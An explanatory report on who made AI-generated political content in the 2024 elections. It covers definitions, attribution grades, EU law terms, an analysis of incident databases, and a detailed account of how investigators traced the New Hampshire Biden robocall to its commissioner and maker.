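# Who made the AI political content of the 2024 elections

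## What counts as AI political content, and who counts as its maker

The national elections of 2024 were the first big round of votes after generative AI came into everyday use. Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video from an instruction in ordinary language. Most people first used it through ChatGPT, a chatbot released by the American company OpenAI in November 2022. Google, Meta and many smaller firms soon released their own systems. By the time voting began, a volunteer with a laptop could draft a speech, clone a candidate's voice or picture a politician in a scene that never took place. It has often been hard to establish who did these things in 2024, and on whose orders. This matters for policy because a safeguard inside one company's chatbot does nothing to stop a forger who uses other software, and a national campaign law does little to stop a forger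 abroad.

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top short-term global risk, largely because AI might let bad actors "flood global information systems with false narratives". The number of people due to vote added to the worry. The Forum put it at almost three billion, while Kalsnes and Schia (2026), in *Protecting democracy*, give more than four billion citizens in 74 countries. The larger figure is about half the world's population, so it probably counts all inhabitants rather than voters. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later review of the evidence, quotes some of the more extreme forecasts, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon". The fears had some basis, since in 2023 an AI-made picture of a bombed Pentagon had set off a brief stock market sell-off, as Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generative Propaganda*.

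Much of the AI political content of the 2024 elections was not the kind people had feared. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, told Daepp and colleagues, for their study of Taiwan and India, that everybody had expected a "scorched earth future" and that India got voter outreach and memes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases they examined. Fact-checking and media literacy groups in Taiwan had trained the public to spot forgeries, and news outlets and fact-checkers in India had formed coalitions with their own units for tracking and analysing deepfakes. In both places government bodies or civic groups had built or bought detection tools. Daepp and colleagues attribute this focus on forgeries partly to the word "deepfake", which led people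 to prepare for one kind of content and overlook the rest.

### AI political content, deepfakes and cheap fakes

AI political content is text, audio, images or video that someone made or altered with generative AI and circulated to influence an election. It need not deceive anyone. A leaflet that a mayor seeking re-election drafts with a chatbot qualifies, as does a forged recording of her taking a bribe. A chatbot's wrong answer to a voter about the polling date does not qualify, because nobody circulated it to sway the vote. Strictly, neither does a scam advertisement in which the prime minister's cloned face recommends an investment. Tallies may still include both. The database that Kapoor and Narayanan analysed, compiled by the magazine *WIRED*, held four such scam videos as well as wrong answers from chatbots. An incident is one entry in such a database, and it may represent a single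 clip or millions of phone calls.

A deepfake, in the narrow sense, is AI-made media that hides its origin and shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The forged bribe recording fits this definition, but a cartoon of the mayor as a lion tamer does not, since nobody would take it for a record of events. Many writers use the word more loosely. Daepp and colleagues found authors applying it to non-consensual images of people, any believable AI depiction of a person or event, any AI portrayal of a person, and even everything that generative AI produces. A count of "deepfakes" can therefore include a candidate's own speech translated by AI.

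*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a "deep fake" as any AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. An invented picture of a flooded polling station could qualify even if it showed no real person. The definition leaves out text, so a forged letter could not qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, interpret the definition broadly. Under them, the maker need not intend to deceive, and "existing" covers things that could plausibly exist, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. Satire of a real politician can also be a deep fake, though the duty to label it is lighter.

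Cheap fakes are misleading media that people make without AI, by cutting, slowing, mislabelling or staging. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, where they argued that successful deception has never required advanced technology. Kapoor and Narayanan give examples from 2024. Someone slowed the speech of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for US president, so that she seemed to slur. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video in which the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said that Narendra Modi would not win. Cheap fakes are easy to mistake for AI-generated ones, and the mistake sends people looking for a tool that nobody used. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the *WIRED* database listed as AI-generated a video that used a hired stage actor.

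### Four kinds of portrayal

Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians into four kinds, by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promotes or derogates (runs down) the politician. The examples below are invented and all concern the same mayor.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes | Soft fake: a cartoon of the mayor as a superhero, holding up a collapsing bridge | Auth fake: a phone greeting in her cloned voice, in a language she does not speak, which her own campaign ordered |
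| Derogates | Deep roast: a video that puts her face on a wailing opera singer | Deep fake: a recording in her cloned voice, promising donors that she will close the hospital |

"Soft" refers to softening a candidate's image, "auth" refers to the candidate's authorisation, and a roast is a form of insult comedy. Makers sometimes signal the use of AI with a label or watermark, but more often it is evident from the cartoonish or over-polished look.

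One cell of the table depends on whether the candidate agreed, which the clip alone does not show. The greeting in the mayor's voice is an auth fake if her office ordered it. If an admirer cloned her voice without asking, the result is hidden and flattering but unauthorised, and does not fit the scheme properly. A forged endorsement by a film star is just as hard to classify, because it promotes the candidate but misuses the star. Under the narrow definition above, the unauthorised greeting and the forged endorsement are both deepfakes. A translated speech that the candidate approved is not, because she has adopted the words as her own.

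Whether AI use is obvious also depends on who is looking. Kapoor and Narayanan reproduce a post, labeled "satire", of AI-generated women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, a reference to fans of the singer Taylor Swift. Donald Trump shared it on his network, Truth Social, alongside a fabricated endorsement from Swift and some real photographs of a supporter. Some people could read the original post as a joke, but the combination implied that Swift and her fans backed him.

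Plenty of AI political content portrays no politician. Daepp and colleagues describe "AIPasta", in which operators have AI reword one message many times so that it looks like many separate opinions. For example, two hundred accounts might each complain about the mayor's bus plan in slightly different words. They also describe "precision propaganda", which tailors content to a narrow group such as a caste or an occupation, and "AI slop", meaning low-quality or absurd filler. They judge the gains in volume, variety and language coverage that AI brings to be a greater danger than realistic forgery. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, sort the 2024 material by what the communicator was doing: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering or spoofing. Their scheme can be applied to content that portrays no politician, but it requires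 judging the communicator's purpose, which is hard when nobody knows who the communicator was.

### Five roles behind one item

Suppose the hospital recording appears a week before the vote. The treasurer of a rival campaign ordered and paid for it, so he is the commissioner. The vendor is the consultancy he bought it from, which sells AI content to campaigns. The consultancy passed the job to a freelance sound engineer, who is the maker because she typed the script into a voice-cloning service. The consultancy then sent the file to a retired teacher who runs a neighbourhood page on Facebook. He put it online, which makes him the first publisher. A radio host with half a million followers then shared it, which makes her the amplifier. Of the five, only the engineer used AI, and the teacher and the host may believe the recording is real.

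One person or firm often fills several roles. A consultancy that does its own production is both vendor and maker, and a hobbyist who posts his own meme has no commissioner. Confusion starts when a news story establishes one role and readers assume another. "A campaign deepfake" may mean that the campaign ordered the item, produced it or passed it on. In the Swift case, Trump's post shows that he amplified the pictures, but not who made them.

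The European Union's regulation on political advertising makes similar distinctions for paid messages. The commissioner is its "sponsor", the person who requests an advertisement or on whose behalf others prepare it. A vendor is a "provider of political advertising services", and the outlet that carries the advertisement is the "political advertising publisher", which must show the sponsor's identity alongside it. The regulation does not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so the retired teacher would probably have no obligations under it if nobody paid him.

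### Four grades of attribution

An attribution is a finding about who made or commissioned an item, together with the evidence for it. Each attribution has one of four grades, based on how strong the finding is.

- Admitted or proved: the person responsible owns up in a way that others can check, or a court or regulator establishes the facts. The sound engineer tells a reporter that she cloned the voice, and produces her invoice.
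- Officially attributed: a public authority, such as an intelligence service or the police, names those responsible without laying all its evidence before the public or a court. The interior ministry announces that a foreign agency paid for the recording and keeps its sources secret.
- Inferred: journalists, researchers or companies work out the likely source from such signs as linked accounts, timing, language errors or a shared stock of images. A newspaper notices that the teacher's page received the file from an address that the consultancy had used before.
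- Unknown: nobody has an answer with evidence behind it. This is a common result; the IPIE's *Global trend of widespread role of GenAI in national elections in 2024*, a press release from an international research panel, gives 46% as the share of incidents with no known source.

The grades record what kind of finding exists, which is only a rough guide to whether the finding is right. A ministry may have its own reasons for blaming a foreign power. An AI company that finds the account used to generate the clip may have better evidence than the ministry, but its finding still counts as inferred until someone admits making the clip or a public body confirms the finding. Motive alone is weak evidence. The hospital recording hurts the mayor, but that is equally consistent with a rival's treasurer, a foreign agency or a bored teenager having made it.

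Each role also gets its own grade, instead of one grade for the whole item. The engineer's confession would prove who made the recording, but the treasurer's part would still be inferred until the payment became known.

### The companies behind the tool, and what EU law calls them

Four further terms describe the path from an AI model, the trained program at the core of an AI product, to an audience. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that offers it to people as a product or service. The user is the person or organisation that makes content with it. The distributor carries that content to its audience and may be a platform, a messaging service or a phone company. For the hospital recording, the developer is the laboratory that trained the voice model, the deployer is the start-up that sells access to it through a website, the user is the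 engineer, and Facebook is a distributor. The radio host is an amplifier, because she chose to pass on this clip. One firm can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it trains models and offers them through ChatGPT. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the engineer could run the software on her own computer with no deployer involved and without the developer seeing what she does with it.

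The AI Act, as worded on European Commission pages, uses two of these words for other parties. A "deployer" is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal non-professional activity. A campaign that clones a voice for its advertisements is therefore a deployer in EU law and a user in the terms above. The company that supplies the system under its own name is the "provider", a word that also covers whoever develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market. A "distributor" makes an AI system available on the EU market, and the term does not refer to carrying clips. Yesiltuna (2026) traces part of the mismatch to the drafting, since an earlier version of the Act said "user" where the final text says "deployer".

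| Role | Name in the AI Act | Name in the EU's political advertising rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider (of a general-purpose model) | None |
| Deployer | Provider (of an AI system) | None |
| User: a campaign or vendor | Deployer | Sponsor, or provider of political advertising services |
| User: a private person | None, for purely personal use | None, for personal opinions |
| Commissioner who leaves the use of AI to an agency | None | Sponsor |
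| Distributor that only carries content | None | Publisher, for paid advertisements |

Since 2 August 2026 the Act has required deployers to disclose deep fakes and providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way. Someone who reads "deployer" in the ordinary industry sense would think the start-up has to disclose deep fakes, but that duty falls on the campaign or its consultancy. The marking duty applies to AI systems, so a developer that releases only a model is not covered, although the European Commission encourages such developers to build marking in.

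The Commission's guidelines also set out who has which duties in a chain like the one behind the hospital recording. The consultancy remains the deployer even though a freelancer did the work for it. The treasurer's campaign is not a deployer if it only commissioned an advertisement, but it may become one if it decided whether and how the consultancy used AI. Facebook has no duty under the Act for content it only transmits, though other EU law may oblige it to act. A person who makes a deep fake of the mayor in a personal capacity and posts it on social media has no duty under the Act to label it, but the company that supplied the tool must still mark the output.

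## What the counts of 2024 cases say about who made them

Nobody kept a full record of the AI political content that circulated in 2024. The only overall figures on who made it come from databases that researchers and journalists built from news stories and fact-checks. Most compilers were studying something else, usually whether the content deceived anyone, so the databases offer less evidence about who made it than their number suggests.

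### How the compilers worked

The largest database comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organisation based in Switzerland. The IPIE set out to record every reported political use of generative AI in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It drew on media coverage from around the world, and a scientific panel vetted the findings. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (IPIE, 2025) reports 215 incidents across four-fifths of the countries. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents, foreign actors 20% and other sources 9%, while 46% had no known source. The IPIE classed 69% as having a harmful role in the election.

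The *WIRED* list that Kapoor and Narayanan analysed for the Knight First Amendment Institute has 78 entries. For each one they decided what the AI was used for and whether anyone meant to deceive, and for the deceptive ones they estimated what the same content would have cost without AI. They judged 39 entries, half the total, not deceptive. In 22 cases candidates or supporters had used AI for campaigning, and in 19 of those the apparent aim was to improve the campaign's materials. (Their published table, *WIRED data*, has 23 campaigning rows, 20 of them not deceptive, but the difference is too small to matter.) They did not code who made the content, though the headlines in the table give some indication. About fifteen name a party or politician as the one using AI, and four name Iran or a Russian operation. Many of the others describe only what the item shows, such as a deepfake in which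 a Bangladeshi politician appears to drop out of the race.

*Spitting Images*, an online map of AI-made political media from the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, had 133 entries by the end of 2024. Each entry lists the type of media, the dates, the countries, a description and the press coverage. There is no field for the maker, though a description may mention one. The map covers audio, images and video, but not text, from 1 September 2023 onward, so it includes that month's Slovak parliamentary election. An item qualifies if it shows a politician's likeness, comes from a candidate or party, or concerns an election. It must also have drawn international media coverage or the attention of fact-checkers. When only a small local outlet has reported an item, the fund looks for a second source. The fund follows mainly English-language media and deletes an entry if the suspected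 fake turns out to be authentic footage.

Gulbrandsen and colleagues did ask which actors were involved. They merged data from two prominent tracking projects, mapped the actors, countries, platforms and types of media, and then sorted the uses by purpose. They studied uses that came to public attention, so their study can organise the known cases better but cannot find cases that both trackers missed. Any comparison between the databases has the same problem. The databases draw on much the same news stories, so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

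### The IPIE percentages worked through

The IPIE figures are the best available on who was behind the incidents, but they support weaker conclusions than a quick reading suggests. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of incidents. It also gives each group's share of the 116 incidents with a known source, and the share it would have if it were responsible for every unknown case.

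| Source | Incidents | Share of all 215 | Share of the 116 with a known source | Share if every unknown case belonged here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates and parties | 54 | 25% | 47% | 71% |
| Foreign actors | 43 | 20% | 37% | 66% |
| Other | 19 | 9% | 16% | 55% |
| Unknown | 99 | 46% | | |

The third and fifth columns are the lower and upper bounds on each group's true share. The foreign share, for example, is at least 43 of the 215 incidents, or 20%, and at most 43 plus 99, or 66%. These ranges are so wide that almost any account of 2024 is consistent with them.

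Even the order of the groups is uncertain, because parties lead foreign actors by only 11 incidents. If all 99 cases of unknown origin came from one or the other, foreign actors would overtake parties if they made at least 56 of them.

Parties made nearly half of the cases with a known source, but the unknown cases probably don't divide up the same way, because the known cases are not a random sample. A candidate who has AI translate her speech publishes it under her own name, so the source is known from the start, while someone who forges a recording hides their identity. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, published by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, gives further details of the IPIE results that fit this explanation. Observers suspected political manipulation in 79% of the untraceable cases, or about 78 incidents. Among the incidents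 related to national parties and candidates, 38% were beneficial, and some of these served civic outreach or accessibility. All the cases with foreign actors were malign.

So the 47% probably overstates parties' role. That does not mean foreign states account for the difference, because a suspected motive, as with the hospital recording, does not identify the maker.

The CIVICUS details also allow a rough estimate of who made the harmful content, which matters most for safeguards. Of about 148 harmful incidents (69% of 215), foreign actors account for 43. If 38% of the party incidents were beneficial, parties account for at most about 33. That leaves at least 72, about half, in the unknown and "other" groups. This calculation relies on second-hand percentages and assumes that "malign" and "harmful" mean the same thing. Still, it suggests that harmful content is less often traced to a known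 source than other content.

The bounds also depend on all 116 attributions being correct, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. A party that shows off its own AI video has admitted making it. People behind foreign operations seldom admit to them, so an entry in the foreign row will usually rest on an official statement or on an inference by researchers or companies. If some of those entries are wrong, the foreign share could be below 20%.

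### Why hired firms hardly appear

Paid commercial actors were involved in 6% of the IPIE cases, or about 13 incidents, according to CIVICUS. They worked alone in nine of these (69%) and with a partisan group, a party, a candidate or a foreign actor in the other four. The nine are probably counted in the "other" row of the table, which would leave only about ten incidents there for everyone else reporters identified, including supporters, satirists and fraudsters.

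Vendors almost certainly did the work in far more than thirteen incidents. The IPIE's main categories record who was behind an incident, and when a firm is hired, that is the client. If the mayor in the earlier examples orders a greeting in her cloned voice from a consultancy, the news story will be about her, and the incident will be counted as a candidate's. A consultancy with ten such clients could account for ten candidate incidents in the database and no commercial ones. The *WIRED* list has a rare headline that mentions the vendor, an Indonesian consulting firm that wrote candidates' speeches with generative AI. If the story had been about one of the candidates, the headline would not have mentioned the firm.

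The nine incidents in which a commercial actor worked "alone" are also odd. Unless the firm was seeking its own profit, for example from advertising, it had a client whom nobody identified. In those cases the count includes the maker but not the commissioner, whereas usually the commissioner is known and the maker is not.

This limits how useful the IPIE breakdown is for questions about safeguards. Rules aimed at campaigns depend on who commissioned the content, and the IPIE shares are a partial guide to that. But a safeguard inside a voice-cloning service applies to whoever types in the script, and the 25% and 6% figures are almost no guide to who that is.

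### What the press does and does not pick up

A case enters one of these databases because a journalist or fact-checker wrote about it, and this affects how the cases are distributed across countries. India and the United States have 30 incidents each in the IPIE data, together 28% of the total. Eight countries had at least ten incidents each and together supplied at least 120 of the 215. Belgium, Finland, Mozambique and several other countries had only one each, and a fifth of the countries had none. Those are mainly places with small populations. CIVICUS's explanations for the low numbers include thinner press coverage, fewer people online and restrictions on free expression.

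The German Council on Foreign Relations' *AI/Democracy Initiative*, a joint project with the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, shows more clearly how press coverage can affect the counts. Its researchers ran keyword searches in a media-monitoring service for six countries and picked out the AI incidents by hand. The United States had the most relevant articles and the most incidents, and South Africa had the fewest of both. The United States may also have had more AI content, but a method that starts from articles cannot show whether the difference comes from more content or more coverage. The researchers acknowledge that their data favour large, well-publicised events and that political actors often have no incentive to reveal their use of AI. The magazine *Rest of World* began its own tracker in April 2024 because it worried that newsrooms would concentrate on the American, British and European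 votes and neglect the Global South, as GIJN's *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections* explains.

Uneven coverage can distort each source's share of the cases as well as the total. In a country where officials and technology companies publish findings on foreign operations, a foreign-made clip has some chance of being recorded as foreign. Where nobody publishes such findings, the same clip is recorded as unknown or left out of the database.

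Newsworthiness is a second filter, which makes ordinary campaign material less likely to be counted. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected material directly from campaigns instead of relying on press reports. They gathered the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates for American federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025, and ran detection software on whatever material they could find. The software flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples as wholly or partly AI-written. The share was 8.2% on X, 7.5% on campaign websites and 3.7% in emails. It also flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images.

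The image figure deserves little weight. The researchers checked their image detector against 340 images, half AI-made and half real, that Chen and colleagues had labelled in an earlier study of X. The detector missed AI images amounting to 16.5% of the sample and wrongly flagged real ones amounting to 5.2%, or about 18 of the 170 real images. At that rate, it would flag about 10% of a collection that contained no AI images. The false alarm rate on the campaigns' images must have been lower, since the detector flagged only 6.1% of them, but false alarms could still make up a large part of that 6.1%.

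The text figure is more reliable, because independent evaluations have found few false positives from the text detector. It amounts to some 2,300 samples over three years, but detectable use rose between 2024 and 2025 in several types of race, so the share for 2024 alone was probably lower. Even so, the total is far larger than the IPIE's 30 American incidents. A paragraph on road repairs that a chatbot drafted for a state legislator is AI political content, but reporters would have little reason to cover it and would not easily find out about it. Gueorguieva and colleagues found only one website that disclosed AI-made content, and no disclosure on any of 505 X posts with images that the detector had flagged. Expense reports helped only a little. They showed that 129 candidates in the sample had paid for AI tools, mostly for outreach or logistics, but the detectors found nothing in the material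 of 48% of them.

Candidates and parties were responsible for a quarter of the AI incidents that made the news. Their share of all AI political content could be much higher, at least in the United States, and most of that extra material would be dull.

Daepp and colleagues point out that trackers mix consensual and benign uses with malicious ones, and that some misuse may also escape both journalists and detection software. AI-reworded posts (AIPasta) are a likely example, since they give a fact-checker no single clip to debunk. Organised operations specialise in this kind of content, so the counts may be too low for foreign actors and hired firms in particular, though nobody knows by how much.

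### Unequal units, different definitions and a few wrong entries

The databases count each case once, whatever its size. The *WIRED* list has one entry for Indian politicians' use of AI for voter outreach, one for a wave of AI videos on TikTok before the British election, and one for a single fake recording of Keir Starmer, then the British opposition leader, swearing at a member of his staff. The German Marshall Fund counts a series of deepfakes with the same narrative as one instance. Shares of incidents are therefore not shares of content, let alone shares of what voters saw or heard. The counts most understate mass outreach by parties and foreign campaigns that produce many versions of one story.

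The IPIE found 69% of incidents harmful, while Kapoor and Narayanan found half deceptive, but much of this gap comes from the difference between "harmful" and "deceptive". Kapoor and Narayanan classed some entries as not deceptive that few people would call harmless, including three on AI images from the far right in France, Italy and Germany, labelled hateful rhetoric, and a pornographic deepfake of the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Adding the non-deceptive entries under hateful rhetoric (three), trolling or defamation (six) and overreliance on AI (five, mostly wrong answers from chatbots) to the 39 deceptive ones gives 53 of 78, or 68%. The near-match with the IPIE is partly luck, because the lists hold different cases, but it suggests that the researchers differ more over definitions than over what happened. CIVICUS describes all 215 IPIE incidents as deepfake disinformation,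 although the IPIE counted every reported political use, including helpful ones.

Some entries do not belong on the lists. Kapoor and Narayanan came across the video with the hired stage actor while estimating costs, not while checking every item for traces of AI, so *WIRED* may have listed other items made without it. The four scam videos and the four reports of wrong chatbot answers are not AI political content either. Without them, 70 entries remain, 35 deceptive and 35 not, so the finding that about half the cases were not deceptive still holds. That is some reassurance about the list, but it has no bearing on who made the items.

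### The share of AI in wider samples

The databases all collect cases of AI use. Researchers who instead took a body of political material and measured how much of it was AI-made mostly found very little.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected several comparisons from fact-checkers. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, documented misinformation about the 2024 US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one. Counting false claims made in words alone would lower AI's share further. However, fact-checkers can debunk a trimmed video by finding the original, whereas an AI voice recording may have no original, so some AI items may be missing from the counts for lack of proof.

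Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave the lowest number. According to CIVICUS, Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on its platforms. CIVICUS links the figure to covert influence campaigns, but a share of all fact-checked misinformation would include content from anyone. Meta is also reporting on its own services. CIVICUS found that Meta published little detail and notes that other platforms released no comparable reports.

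Evidence from India does not rely on platforms' own reports or on fact-checkers' choices of what to examine. For *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella gathered more than a million pieces of content from over 1,000 WhatsApp groups in rural India and examined about 2,000 viral items. He found a "minimal presence" of generative AI, mostly images and videos. In related work on viral WhatsApp messages in India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858, about 1%, contained AI-made content. That count left out text messages and audio, and cloned voices are among the easiest fakes to share by phone. The groups are also not a representative sample of Indian voters. Still, it is hard to imagine an error so large that AI content was actually common.

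Chen and colleagues, whose work Gueorguieva and colleagues drew on, estimated that about 12% of the images in X posts about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-made. This share is higher than the figures from Meta and WhatsApp but consistent with them, because Chen and colleagues counted every AI image, including jokes and decoration, while Meta counted only items that fact-checkers had judged to be misinformation.

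The 2025 Canadian federal election, a year later, shows how much the two measures can differ. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit and classed 5.9% of the election-related images as deepfakes, a term they used loosely for AI-made pictures. Most were benign or not political. The harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X, although realistic fabrications attracted more engagement than the rest. The detector flagged 9.2% of the images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those from left-leaning ones. These figures are evidence about who posted the images, and those accounts may not have made them.

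## Tracing a maker: the New Hampshire robocall and the Slovak recording

The IPIE found no known source for 46% of its incidents, and its other attributions rest on evidence of very uneven quality, as two fake recordings show. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice, and within about five weeks the man who ordered it and the man who made it had both admitted their roles. In September 2023 a forged recording of a conversation about rigging the vote spread through Slovakia two days before a parliamentary election, and nobody has yet established who made it.

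The Slovak vote was held before 2024, but officials and commentators kept citing it as a warning for that year. Rosenworcel (2024), in *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, cited it when the American telecoms regulator, which she then chaired, took action over the New Hampshire calls. She described a single clip in which a candidate backed both election fraud and higher beer prices, but there were two clips.

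### Evidence that can identify a maker

The best evidence is usually an admission with details that others can check. If the sound engineer in the earlier example confessed to forging the hospital recording and handed over her project file, there would be little doubt about her part. A bare confession is weaker evidence, since people boast and some take the blame for others. Even an honest maker may not know who was behind her client.

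Payment records can connect the maker to whoever paid. A transfer from a rival campaign's treasurer to a consultancy proves only that money moved between them, so investigators also need an invoice or a message showing what it bought. Payers can hide their identity by using cash or a relative's account.

Companies that offer AI tools online can often see which account generated a file, along with the script, the time, the payment card and the internet address. If a company finds the hospital recording among its stored outputs, it can be nearly certain which account produced it, but not who was using it, because people share and steal accounts. The log may contain no trace of the client, and if the engineer ran an open-weight model on her own computer, no company has a log. Specialists can sometimes tell from traces in the sound which tool made a clip, but that only narrows the search to the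 tool's customers, possibly millions of people.

Phone calls are easier to trace than most online posts. Each company that carries a call keeps a record of the company that passed it on, so investigators can work backwards to the customer who placed it. Callers can falsify the number on the recipient's screen, which is called spoofing, but this does not alter the companies' records. Tracing a call identifies its sender, who may have had no part in making the audio.

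Metadata is information that software stores inside a file, such as the time of creation, the program and sometimes the device. It can disprove an account that conflicts with the recorded times, but it seldom identifies anyone. Many platforms strip it from uploaded files, and anyone with free software can rewrite it. The creation time may also be only that of the last export. If the engineer finished the voices in May and laid them over a photograph in September, the video file would carry the September date.

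Groups that publish a lot of material tend to reuse servers, web addresses, advertising accounts and page administrators, which can tie an anonymous item to a known operation. Investigators still have to identify the people behind that operation. The link can also be mistaken, because unrelated customers may rent space from the same hosting company and a careful forger can imitate another group's habits.

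Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, so they may know who gave an order even when no public trace exists. Outsiders cannot check their findings, and governments choose which ones to publish. An official's suspicion is weaker than an agency's finding, though news reports often fail to distinguish the two.

### The New Hampshire call, link by link

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who says he has worked on campaigns in 38 states, commissioned the New Hampshire call. The fullest account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. The agency's investigators obtained emails, text messages and payment records by subpoena, and interviewed Kramer jointly with New Hampshire's justice department.

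On Friday 19 January Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a firm that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to make about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew AI tools, a New Orleans street magician whom the FCC calls only "Individual-1". Kramer told investigators that he had written the script himself and had included "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase. The magician typed the script into a voice tool on Eleven Labs' website and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 through Venmo, a payment app. FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks remarked in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024) that an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150 were all Kramer had needed.

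Kramer then sent Voice Broadcasting the audio, a list of likely Democratic voters and the number to display as the caller ID. The FCC withheld the name of the number's owner, but the League of Women Voters, a civic group that later sued over the calls, identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. She was also treasurer of a group asking Democrats to write Biden's name on their ballots, and Kramer had found her number in the group's filings with the Federal Election Commission. He said he chose a local number because people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer calls from their own state.

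Voice Broadcasting used Life Corporation's equipment; the two companies were under the same ownership. Life passed calls to phone companies, including Lingo Telecom, that could put them on the public network. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday 21 January, two days before the presidential primary, the firms had placed 9,581 calls. The voice told Democrats to save their vote for November and warned that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump.

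With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting had added the closing sentence, which told people to call Sullivan's number to get off the list and was not in Biden's voice. Kramer later said on a podcast that the firm knew nothing about the scheme. Somebody there had handled the audio closely enough to add to it, though that does not prove that they knew it was fake. Kramer also said that the magician had not known how he would use the recording. But the email that came with the script mentioned a launch at around six on Sunday, so the magician at least knew that Kramer meant to put it out.

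### How investigators reached Kramer

During the Sunday calls, puzzled voters began phoning Sullivan to get off a list she knew nothing about. She reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning. By 31 January the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspect calls under a 2019 law, had identified Lingo as the company that put some of the calls onto the network. Lingo named Life, which answered a subpoena on 7 February by naming Voice Broadcasting and its client Kramer.

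The authorities therefore had Kramer's name more than two weeks before anyone confessed in public. On 23 February the magician told NBC News that Kramer had paid him for the recording, and three days later Kramer accepted responsibility. The two men's admissions identified who wrote the script and who made the voice, which phone records could not have shown, and the emails and Venmo payments supported their accounts. The FCC relied on the magician's interview and an audio analysis by Pindrop, a voice-security company, to identify the tool, and cited no account log from Eleven Labs.

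Kramer had expected that the call would not be traced to him. On the Monday morning he texted the magician a link to a news story with the comment "shhhhhhh", and later told him that nobody could trace a spoofed call. The magician also disclosed a request to delete emails that showed Kramer's role.

American phone companies have a system for exposing spoofed numbers, called STIR/SHAKEN, but it failed here. The company that first puts a call on the network vouches for the caller's number at one of three levels. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Lingo gave 3,978 of the calls the highest level, relying on a one-page, tick-the-box form from 2021 in which Life had promised to check its own customers' numbers. The false assurance made other companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. It did not hinder the tracing, which used the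 companies' records of who had passed calls to whom.

The evidence is firmer on who was responsible than on how many calls were made. Life had reported 9,581 calls, but Lingo raised its own count to 13,235 shortly before the FCC published its notice, and the FCC had no time to check the new figure. Kramer, who confessed, recalled sending the message to 5,000 people.

### A fine, an acquittal and a civil judgment

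To reach $6 million, the FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The law firm Covington (2024) points out that the FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the main robocall law, even though it had ruled in February 2024 that the law covers AI-generated voices. Kramer's offence was the false caller ID, so he could have faced the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, which settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

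New Hampshire charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. In June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted him on all charges (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Kramer had admitted orchestrating the calls (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025), so the verdict does not reopen the question of who was behind them. The jury had to decide only whether the state had proved the crimes it charged.

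In March 2024, the League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call also sued. In the League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025), they permanently dropped their claims against Lingo, with neither side paying the other's costs. Voice Broadcasting and Life accepted a consent judgment (League of Women Voters, 2025) and promised a compliance plan to keep similar calls off their systems. Neither the magician nor Eleven Labs was a defendant.

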